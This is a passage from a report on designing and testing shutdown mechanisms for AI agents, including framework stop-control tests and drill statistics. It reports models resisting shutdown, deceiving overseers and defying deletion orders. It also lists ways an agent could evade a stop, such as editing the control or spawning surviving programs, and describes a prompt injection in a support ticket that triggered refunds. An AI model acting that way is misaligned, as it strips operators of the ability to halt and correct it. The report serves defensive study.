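| The servers running the model | The program keeps running, with requests already sent. | Model provider |
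| The processors | Export controls limit who can obtain chips, but not what existing chips run. | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain. | Utility or data centre |

A shutdown order cannot reach a copy of the system that nobody knows about. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes the same point about governments, which must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. Even with a complete list of sites, the order could fail if nobody can reach the people in charge of them, for example because a telephone number is out of date. Feldgoise and colleagues include how to contact the owner of each mechanism among the questions to answer before issuing a shutdown order.

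The owner may also refuse. When the Conficker computer worm spread from November 2008, containing it depended on voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The invoice company can reduce this risk by putting the duty to stop into its contracts with cloud providers and customers.

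### Halting

Engineers can tell the model to stop, or they can end the program that acts on its output. Perez describes an instruction to the model as only one more consideration for it to weigh, and Biyani and colleagues found that some models kept working even after verifying that the order was genuine. But the program is conventional software. If engineers end it, close its accounts or cut its connection, nothing will carry out the model's output, even if the model refuses to stop.

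This is why the company's claim says "whatever the model outputs", and why its test uses an agent told to keep running.

Ending the program can also fail. The agent may have permission to edit the software meant to stop it, or administrator rights on the server where that software runs. It may also have started a second program that does not depend on the first. Operators can guard against tampering by placing the control on separate equipment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *Sentry*, an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors agents from outside the machine that hosts them. NVIDIA says Sentry can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary, but this claim does not cover work the agent has already sent elsewhere.

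It is uncertain how much resistance to prepare for. Perez reviews experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or deceived the people overseeing them, but cautions that the situations were artificial and that the models often suspected they were being tested. The experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that it is common.

### End of effects

To stop an AI system, engineers have to end its process (the running program) and separately revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that other organisations' systems accept). If they only end the process, a bank that accepts one of these keys will still accept it from any other program that has a copy. If they only revoke that key, the process can continue with other keys, and the bank may still make a payment it has already accepted.

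Doing both may not be enough. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counter-example in which an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The person stopping it then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's key and sees its process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a program on another computer can pick it up and complete the transaction.

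The agent may also have used its key to obtain other keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends deleting the agent's whole identity and making sure the deletion reaches every connected system. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking one credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. Both measures remove permission for new actions, but they don't recall a payment that is already in a queue.

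Lu addresses the remaining work through "coordinated shutdown". While the agent runs, the system records everything the agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved, in a place the agent cannot alter. When a stop is needed, a controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access.

The order of these steps matters because stopping an agent can trigger other work. Lu describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers have to disable that task before they end the agent, because ending the agent would start the task. On the 1898 railway, by contrast, a missing signal made the driver stop. The drawback of this precaution is that the agent keeps running while the controller disables whatever depends on it.

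One way to limit that harm is to block the effects where they would occur. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each outside service installs a "fence", after which it refuses any action that relies on the withdrawn authority. Other people's work can continue, even through the same shared program, if it has separate authorisation. In their simulation, cancellation alone did not stop an already scheduled action, and neither did withdrawing the authority centrally without a fence. The service rejected the action when the fence was in place. The simulation involved no real outside services, so it supports the design but does not show that banks or cloud companies would install such fences.

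Some effects are final before anyone can react. In Perez's "liquidated portfolio" scenario, an agent sells investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations, and stopping the agent does not reverse the sales. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. The invoice company's first four links take up to six minutes from the moment the agent orders a bad payment. If the bank held payments to new accounts for ten minutes, an engineer could still cancel the bad payment.

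### Safe state

A stopped system can still be dangerous, because stopping it can disable something that was preventing harm. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

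Machinery standards distinguish between ways of stopping a machine because the way it stops affects its safety. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines several stop categories, summarised by the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts, leaving their motion uncontrolled. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes and removes it once the machine has stopped. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes how the controller carries out both. A category 0 stop cuts power to the robot's drive units at once. A category 1 stop, the default, uses the motors to brake the robot and cuts the power after about one second.

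A category 0 stop of the invoice agent would end every program and block every login at once. If the agent were halfway through 200 payments, the bank might have received 120 while the company's records showed only 100, and whoever finished the job could pay 20 suppliers twice. In a category 1 stop, the system would start no new payments, finish and record the current one, save a list of the rest, and only then end the programs and block the logins.

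A Category 1 stop leaves cleaner records, but it gives a malicious or badly confused agent more time to act. The company can reduce that risk by having ordinary software do the cleanup without input from the model, and by setting a timer outside the agent that cuts everything off after a few seconds, even if the cleanup is unfinished. It should also decide in advance which kind of stop to use for each alarm. A formatting error in the invoices would justify a controlled stop, and payments to a thief's account an immediate one.

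Other people may depend on the stopped system. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts it to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and the population has no other supply for days. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while their AI is stopped. For the invoice company, this means having staff who can still pay an urgent bill by hand.

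The system also has to stay stopped. Under NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the machine's initial state, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. Cloud software, by contrast, often automatically restarts a program that has ended unexpectedly. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a partial safeguard in NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents inside a sandbox. Restarting the sandbox produces new credentials and invalidates the old ones, so an earlier copy cannot keep using them. But an agent that restarts automatically could receive the new credentials, so the operator also has to disable automatic restarts.

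### Confirmation

Someone has to check that the first six links have worked, and the agent's own report that it has stopped is poor evidence. Lu recommends an independent verifier and gives the example of a control meant to block connections from a test environment to the internet. The verifier examines a separately collected record of network traffic, rather than the control's settings, to see whether the control blocked a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control can change that record or the criteria for passing.

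Checking each place separately can still give a false result. One service may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and another may report that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but work is still on its way. Zhu and Wang therefore require the records to show, for every message between services, whether the receiving service accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.

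The protocol gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the withdrawn authority can produce no new effects through any service on the protocol's list. "Not quiescent" means the check found something still active. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and this verdict never becomes a pass when time runs out. A service that offers no reliable way to check or block its pending work can only produce an indeterminate result. For the invoice company, the whole claim would remain unconfirmed if even one customer's cloud provider did not answer.

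Cutting the power can make it harder to confirm that the system has stopped, since it may destroy the logs that would show what happened. A lack of confirmation can also create a new danger. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, and it worked, but nobody told them so. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An engineer who hears nothing after ordering a stop might similarly resort to a much broader shutdown, such as disconnecting a whole data centre.

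Perez finds that the EU's AI Act obliges companies to notify one another and the authorities about risks and incidents, but does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

### Failure modes of the seven links

| Link | Failure modes | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff misread a real alarm. The agent drifts in steps too small to trigger one. The agent alters the records that the monitor uses. | The operator's monitoring team |
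| Decision | The person with authority hesitates. The person who sees the danger has no authority. An impostor orders a stop. | Duty engineers and the managers who set their authority |
| Delivery | A running copy is missing from the list. The owner of a site cannot be reached or refuses. The agent carries on when communication fails. | The operator, model provider, cloud providers and customers, each for their own sites |
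| Halting | The stop relies on the model's cooperation. The agent can change the stop control. A second program survives. | Whoever runs the agent's program |
| End of effects | Queued work goes ahead. A derived credential still works. Loss of the agent's signal starts a new task. | The operator, and the banks and other services that accept the agent's instructions |
| Safe state | Half-finished work leaves false records. People depend on a service that has no fallback. The agent restarts automatically. | The operator and the organisations that depend on the agent |
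| Confirmation | The check relies on the agent's own report. It misses messages in transit. Someone counts missing evidence as a pass. | An independent verifier, using records from cloud providers and other services |

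## How can an operator test each step of an existing shutdown mechanism?

An operator can test all seven links on the system it already runs, but it first needs a list of everything the stop order has to reach. If the invoice company does not know how many copies of its agent are running, it cannot tell how many a stop order missed.

### Listing everything that has to stop

The company's list should include:

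- every running copy of the agent, on its own servers and in its customers' accounts
- every sub-agent, meaning an agent that the first agent started, directly or through others
- every credential that any of them can use, including keys they obtained by using other keys
- every scheduled job and queued message that could still act after the copies have ended.

The company takes the entries from cloud providers, banks and scheduling software, not from the agent's own report. Beside each entry, it writes who can stop that activity and a phone number that someone has recently tried.

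Many organisations would find this difficult. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running on their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

Bills are a useful cross-check because a forgotten copy still costs money. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recounts how four agents ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages in a loop. Every automatic health check reported that the system was fine, and nobody noticed the loop until someone opened an invoice for $47,000.

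The company can also test the search. Someone who is not compiling the list starts ten harmless copies in various accounts without registering them. If the search finds only eight, the list probably omits other copies too.

### Measurements and pass criteria

The company appoints a drill director who is not on the duty rota. The director writes down the pass criteria before anyone runs a test. Most of the time limits below come from the company's seven claims, and the rest are invented for illustration.

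| Link | Measurement | Pass criterion | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the agent's forbidden payment order to the alarm on each engineer's phone | Both phones within one minute, for every planted order | That the monitor would notice misconduct of a kind nobody planted |
| Decision | Time from alarm to stop order, and the number of needless stops | A valid order within three minutes in every drill, and at most one needless stop in ten false alarms | That an engineer would stop the agent when doing so is very expensive |
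| Delivery | Copies reached as a share of the inventory, and the time taken to reach the last one | All copies within one minute | That the inventory is complete |
| Halting | Time from receiving the order to the end of the last process, according to the host computers | All processes within one minute, without the model's cooperation | That the stop would withstand an attack the testers did not think of |
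| End of effects | Marked actions that a service accepts after the last copy ends, and logins that still work | None | That actions through other services have stopped, or that anyone can reverse earlier ones |
| Safe state | Differences between the company's payment records and the bank's, time to pay an urgent invoice by hand, and unplanned restarts | No differences, payment within an hour, and no restart within 24 hours | That staff could manage without the agent for a month |
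| Confirmation | The verifier's verdict, compared with what the testers know to be true | The correct verdict within ten minutes, in every run | That services missing from the verifier's records are inactive |

### Testing the alarm and the people who answer it

To test detection, a tester makes the agent order a one-penny payment to an account that the company owns but no customer has approved. The monitor should treat this like any other forbidden payment, but if it doesn't, nobody loses money. The tester varies the amount, the customer and the time of day, and sometimes has the agent reach the forbidden payment through a series of small steps.

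Each planted order needs several repetitions because a monitor may catch it once and miss it the next time. According to Scribner, Anthropic's monitoring caught 8 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. A single trial of each attack could have made the monitoring look reliable against some of those 12.

An operator should measure response time from the moment the agent acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. That target excludes the time the system takes to surface the activity and the half-hour that staff have after the alert to rule out a false alarm.

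*Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent at a real company that gained elevated permissions and carried out a deletion in nine seconds. An operator should therefore base its time limit for stopping an agent on how fast that agent can do harm. If the agent can do harm faster than people can respond, the test should time the automatic pause instead.

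To test the decision step, the drill director sends a planted alarm to the duty engineers without warning them. The drills should happen at random times, including nights and weekends. Some of the alarms should be false, because otherwise the engineers could pass by stopping the agent after every alarm. In other drills, an impostor should try to order the stop.

Timing both the alarm and the shutdown order matters because people may not act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI is now building a fallback that would end an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time. An operator with such a fallback can test it by telling both engineers to ignore an alarm.

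### Testing whether everything stops

To test delivery, the company makes a new inventory of the copies minutes before the drill, orders a stop, and uses the host computers' records to count how many copies received the order. It should report the time for the slowest copy, because an average over the copies that responded would leave out any that never received the order.

The test should cover a lost connection to the stop control. In Hemingway's simplest design, the agent's program checks an external stop flag, a stored on-or-off setting, before each step. The sample code lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although the post recommends that controls stop the agent when something goes wrong. A tester can find this kind of fault by deleting the flag or cutting the connection to it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* suggests having the agent switch to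 a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with the stop control.

The sample program also shows how one safeguard can hide a fault in another. As a second safeguard, it ends after 50 steps of about a fifth of a second each, or about ten seconds in total. A tester who set the flag and looked a minute later would find the agent stopped even if the flag had done nothing. To avoid this, the tester can disable the step limit during the test or check whether the flag or the step limit ended the program.

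The halting test must not depend on the model's cooperation. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found chatbots will defy orders and deceive users if asked to delete another model. For this test, the company can replace the model with a short script that answers every request to stop with another payment instruction. The script resists the same way every time, while a model told to resist may not, and the script cannot improvise an escape.

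Testers should give the stop order while a copy of the agent is in the middle of a long task, because a program that checks for orders only between steps will finish the current step first. They should then use the agent's own logins to try to edit or disable the stop control, or to start a second program that would keep running after the stop order. Every attempt should fail. Scripted tests can't cover everything a clever model might try, so a red team should look for other ways to get around the control.

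### Testing what remains afterwards

To test whether the system's effects end, the testers prepare several one-penny payments to the company's own account, each with a unique reference. Just before the stop, they leave one in a queue, schedule one for the next morning and have a sub-agent handle another. After the last copy ends, they search the bank's records for those references and try every login from a different computer. They have to keep watching until the scheduled payment is due, since a ten-minute watch would miss it.

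To test the safe state, the company stops the agent partway through a batch of small payments. The clerks compare its records with the bank's and pay an urgent invoice by hand. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, advises companies to make sure they can reverse an agent's actions and to keep backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot reach. During the drill, the clerks should also restore some records from a backup to check that it works.

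The company keeps its cloud software's normal restart settings, reboots the host computers and waits a day to see whether any copy of the invoice agent starts again. An engineer then makes an authorised restart. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat returns people to the situation they started with. That warning concerns catastrophes, but restarting the invoice agent with the same faulty instruction would also repeat the bad payments. The drill director can leave a harmless fault in the agent's settings to test whether the engineer's restart checks find it.

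The confirmation test needs runs with different correct verdicts. In one run, everything stops, and the correct verdict is "quiescent", in Zhu and Wang's terms. In another, the testers deliberately leave a harmless copy running, and the correct verdict is "not quiescent". In a third, they withhold one cloud provider's records, and the correct verdict is "indeterminate". If the company tested only complete stops, a verifier that always reported success would pass. An engineer should also try to alter the outside log, and the attempt should fail.

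Finally, someone who did not run the tests checks that the company has removed the script, restored the step limit and cancelled the test logins. Testing can leave a safeguard disabled, as it could with the switch at Buncefield.

### How often to repeat the tests

Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, use periodic "proof tests" to find dangerous faults in equipment that sits idle until an emergency. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for automatic protection systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for process industries.

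These tests are needed because components fail at random and the equipment's own diagnostic checks miss some dangerous failures, according to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The longer the equipment goes without a test, the more likely it is to have such a fault.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year, and each test finds any fault so that the operator can repair it. Just after a test, the chance that a fault is present is zero. After *t* years it is about λ*t*, provided that this number is small. It therefore rises in an almost straight line to λ*T* just before the next test, *T* years after the last one. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the average is half the final value:

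Average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

To illustrate with made-up figures, if λ is 0.02 per year (one hidden fault in 50 years) and the company tests every quarter, the average probability of failure in an emergency is 0.02 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

Control Global's *SIS* (2018) defines proof test coverage as the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that a proof test can detect. Many tests have less than 100% coverage, though engineers used to assume they reached it. exida, a firm that assesses safety equipment, points out that the simplified equations in IEC 61508 assume proof tests reveal every hidden fault.

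Suppose instead that the quarterly tests reveal 70% of faults, and the other 30% remain hidden until a complete overhaul every five years. The calculation then has two parts:

- Faults that the quarterly tests reveal: 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.00175
- Faults that wait for the overhaul: 0.3 × 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.015

The total is about 0.017, or one failure in 60 emergencies, and nearly 90% of it comes from the faults the quarterly tests cannot reveal. Testing every month would reduce the total only to about 0.016, but improving the quarterly tests until they revealed 90% of faults would reduce it to about 0.007.

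The company can estimate test coverage by counting how many of the failure modes in its link records the tests would reveal. If the tests would reveal 14 of 20 equally likely failure modes, coverage is 70%. Unlisted failure modes would make the true figure lower.

According to HSE, equations like this one are suitable only for safety functions that face at most one emergency a year, and no more than two for every proof test. An operator that stops its agents every week should instead count how many of those stops fail. The formula also assumes that faults arise at random over time. This is roughly true of an expired login, but a design mistake in the stop software exists from the first day, and repeating a test that cannot detect the mistake does not help.

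No AI operator appears to have published the failure records needed to calculate λ for a shutdown mechanism. Until one does, a company can use the formula to compare testing schedules, but not to obtain a trustworthy probability of failure.

### How many clean trials are enough

The company can also estimate a link's reliability by repeating a test many times. If a link fails in 5% of trials, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if the company sees 59 straight successes, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. By the same calculation, after 299 trials without a failure it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

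Smaller numbers of trials show little about the failure rate. The delivery record shown earlier required success in all ten runs, but at the same level of confidence, ten successes show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Showing directly that it is below the 0.0025 in the illustrative calculation would take 1,197 trials without a failure, or about 300 years of quarterly tests.

If one of the 59 trials fails, the company cannot replace it with a 60th and claim the same result. A plan that allows one failure would have required 93 trials, and the company would have had to choose it in advance.

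All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real emergencies and are independent of each other. If the company performs 299 stops on a quiet Tuesday with ten idle copies, it learns little about stopping 200 busy ones on a Saturday night. Performing 59 stops within an hour with the same valid login hardly tests for expired logins. The company should vary the time, load, customers and age of the logins, giving most weight to the conditions in which it expects to need a stop.

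The company can run hundreds of automated trials of the delivery and halting links overnight. But 59 unannounced drills for the duty engineers, at one a week, would take more than a year, and the engineers would start to expect them. The evidence for the decision link will therefore usually be weaker than for the other two, which is a reason to add an automatic stop that does not wait for a person.

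### Costs and hazards of live drills

TechTarget recommends running controlled shutdown drills under several failure scenarios while the agent is in production. These drills reveal faults that may not appear in a test environment, such as those caused by a customer's unusual network settings, but they also interrupt real work.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how disruptive and expensive a stop can be. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A significant number of other research tasks were still on hold in August. OpenAI attributes "great cost and delays" to its new security standards, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. An engineer who knows how much delay and expense a real stop could cause may hesitate in a way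 that a much shorter drill will not reveal.

Engineers who come to expect drills may treat a real alarm as another exercise, so the drill director should require a full response to every alarm and agree on a phrase that means "this is real". A real attack could also begin while the company has weakened a safeguard for testing, so the monitoring around the test has to stay on.

Testing a stop control with an agent that resists it can be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests of their hacking ability, which OpenAI ran without the filters that normally block such behaviour. A company that wants a capable model to attack its stop control should first run the test in an isolated environment, with no real customer logins.

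### Partial tests

Refineries have a similar problem with shutdown valves, because fully closing one can halt production. Operators can instead run a partial stroke test, which moves the valve only part of the way. This can reveal that the valve is stuck but not that it leaks when closed, so they still have to close it completely from time to time. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* explains that the coverage of a partial test depends partly on how engineers physically carry it out.

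The invoice company has several equivalents. It can halt the agent for one customer at a time, revoke a spare login that no live work uses, or send a practice order that every copy acknowledges without stopping. The practice order tests whether orders reach the copies, but not whether the copies would halt.

Using HSE's method, an engineer can estimate the effect of combining partial and full tests by splitting a component's faults by failure mode and calculating each group separately. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 faults per year, if weekly partial tests reveal 70% of faults and a yearly full drill reveals the rest, the average probability of failure is about 0.0031. That is close to the 0.0025 for perfect quarterly tests, and it requires one full interruption a year instead of four.

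Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, from escalating measures such as cutting off networks or power. The quick reset makes it practical to test circuit breakers in live drills. Nobody could responsibly cut a region's electricity as an exercise, so for the broadest measures, officials would have to rely on partial tests and on rehearsing decisions without carrying them out.

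### Testing again after a change

After a change to the system or its staff, the company repeats the tests that the change could affect:

- A new model may misbehave in new ways, so detection and the red team's attacks on the stop control need retesting.
- A new customer adds places where the agent runs, which affects the inventory, delivery, end of effects and confirmation.
- New duty engineers need an unannounced drill.
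- New cloud software may restart programs differently, which affects halting and the safe state.

After a change, the company can keep counting earlier clean trials only if it can explain why the change makes no difference to that link. If the agent changes every month in ways that affect the link, the company needs to run about ten trials a day to reach 299 clean trials before the next change.

### What AI developers have published

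No leading AI developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill, such as how long staff took to order the stop or how many copies of the model it reached. The nearest thing is one company's answer to a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Asked which emergency measures it had in place, the company ticked "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months".

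The Chinese developer Z.ai selected it, along with every other measure on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) had already recorded the same statement from Z.ai that November. Neither document describes what happened in the drill, and the wording would also fit a drill in which nobody stopped a running system.

OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "Other" and named no drill, and the survey results show no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic referred to its published policies. OpenAI described its response plans and said it had successfully withdrawn a GPT-4o update that it had found too flattering and restored an earlier version. That was a real use of an emergency control, which is in some ways better evidence than a drill. But replacing one version of a chatbot with another is weak evidence of whether OpenAI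 could halt agents that keep working after an order to stop.

OpenAI has since made more specific commitments. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes software, still under development, that would find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. OpenAI is also adding decoys to catch misbehaving agents, along with automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. It promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company described similar plans for automated shutdown to two members of Congress. The automated probes could become a kind of continuous proof test if OpenAI published what they cover and how often a control fails.

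China has issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines call on providers to prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, respond quickly and then assess their own response. An assessment after a real emergency would contain the measurements needed for a drill, but others could learn from it only if the provider released it.

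Most companies' written policies are also too vague to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and measures against loss of control were among the weakest. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision. The scores apply to documents, so a company could be better prepared than its policy suggests. But if a company only says it "may consider" a step, no drill can show that it broke its policy by not taking that step. The company has to name the person who gives the order, the event that requires it and the number of minutes allowed before outsiders can judge the decision link.

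## What have tests of existing stop controls found?

AI companies have published almost nothing about their own shutdown drills, but researchers can test the stop controls in open-source software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, which are ready-made versions of the program that turns a model's text into actions. Most frameworks offer three stop controls: a cancel command, a time limit, and an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action.

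### Four clauses and four failures

Khan, an independent researcher in London, wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect of these controls:

1. While the agent waits for a person's decision, none of the run's gated actions (those the operator wants to control) happens.
2. An action that a person has rejected never happens.
3. When the agent resumes after a pause, each action happens at most once.
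4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action takes effect.

An action "happens" when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery.

No framework has a formal specification that guarantees all this, but their manuals imply it. For example, the manual for LangGraph, the framework Khan studied most closely, describes the ability to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". Khan therefore describes a breach as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves each framework's developers to judge whether it is a bug.

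For each clause, Khan built the smallest workflow that could break it. He used plain functions in place of the model. The pause, the cancel command and the time limit are all part of the framework, so a model would only have added randomness. Each action added one line to a log, so the log recorded when the action happened and how many times. He decided in advance what would count as a violation, so each test gives a yes or a no. For the first clause, a violation was a line added to the log during the pause.

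The tests look for four main failures, which the invoice company could meet as follows.

- **Sibling leak.** The agent does two things at once: it asks a clerk to approve a new supplier, and it pays that supplier's first invoice. The gate pauses only the branch that asked, so the payment goes out while the clerk is still deciding. If the clerk says no, it is too late, which breaks the second clause as well as the first.
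- **Replay.** The agent makes a payment and then, within the same step, asks for approval to continue. When the clerk agrees, the framework runs the whole step again from the start and pays twice.
- **Cancellation orphan.** An engineer cancels the run and the framework confirms it. A payment tool that was running on a separate thread (a part of the program that works alongside the rest) then finishes its payment.
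- **Timeout zombie.** The framework reports that time has run out, and the payment goes through afterwards.

### What the six frameworks did

None of the six met the whole contract. In this table, "yes" means that the failure occurred.

| Framework | Sibling leak | Replay | Cancellation orphan | Timeout zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
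| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but the action still takes effect after the deadline |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with a gate leaked. CrewAI has no gate to leak, because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

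The clean results show that developers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks save completed work, so they don't repeat a payment after a pause. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer discovers the problem while building the agent. Cancellation is less predictable. In LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's, it worked for tools written to be interruptible but failed for tools on a separate thread. An operator that tested only one kind could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

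Answering the pause faster would not prevent the sibling leak, because the second action finishes within the step that raised the pause, before anyone can answer. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds on LangGraph, with 20 runs at each of five lengths, and the action leaked every time.

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight steps and one approval gate, to check that his small workflows were not special cases. LangGraph works in rounds and runs everything that is ready in a round together. All 577 actions that shared a round with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the gate ran, nor did any of the 331 actions on other branches that were due in later rounds. A developer who uses LangGraph can therefore avoid the leak by placing every irreversible action after the gate instead of in parallel with it. He did not run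 the random workflows on the other frameworks.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known "durable execution" engine, which records each completed step so that it can recover after a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, even when he forced it to replay the entire history of a run. But a second action still went ahead during an approval pause, and an action still took effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how tools learn they have been cancelled. Khan does not count these results as broken promises, because Temporal's manual describes cancellation this way and never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others. An operator that moved to Temporal would still have to solve three of the four problems.

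LangGraph's developers had merged a partial fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs in January, but a maintainer's request for a general solution was still open in July 2026. Khan also reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its progress. After an identical crash, one computer repeated the agent's actions and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repeated actions, and three proposed fixes were pending. Khan's results apply to particular releases, such as LangGraph 1.2.7 and version 0.17.7 of OpenAI's framework, so an operator should rerun the tests on its own version and after each update.

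### How often a model triggers the leak

These tests show what the frameworks allow, but the leak occurs in use only if a model also requests a sensitive action and something else in the same turn. Khan tested four models, all now superseded, on three tasks that tend to produce such requests, and ran each task 100 times per model on LangGraph.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 (44%) |
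| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 |

That makes 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Every request of the risky kind leaked. This was to be expected, because Khan's test workflow put the sensitive action on a branch beside the gate, where earlier tests had already shown that actions leak. The experiment's new findings are how often models make such requests and how much the models differ.

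The rate was far lower on tasks that Khan did not write. He recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools in τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer service for shops and airlines. The models requested a sensitive action in 71 of these turns and never combined one with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more sensitive actions in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any, while Claude never did. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time.

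The frameworks do not enforce that habit, so it protects an operator only while it lasts. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also provoke the leak. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o made the risky request in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds went out during the approval pause.

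Khan found 13 public reports of related failures from other users, but none of these users said that a second action had gone ahead while they were deciding. A user might never notice this, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that it does not happen. The evidence for the sibling leak therefore comes from experiments.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework has only three options when two branches of one step can act at the same time and an approval gate pauses only its own branch. The other branch's action can leak by going ahead before the decision. If it waits instead, either the framework's scheduler must delay every branch that acts, which loses the speed of running them in parallel, or a separate checkpoint must hold only the action in question.

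A framework could include such a checkpoint, but Khan built his outside the frameworks so that one design works with all of them. His checkpoint, SoundGate, must approve each action immediately before it takes effect. It holds an action until a person decides, and it keeps blocking any action that a person has rejected. It also blocks an action from being released twice and blocks all actions from a cancelled run.

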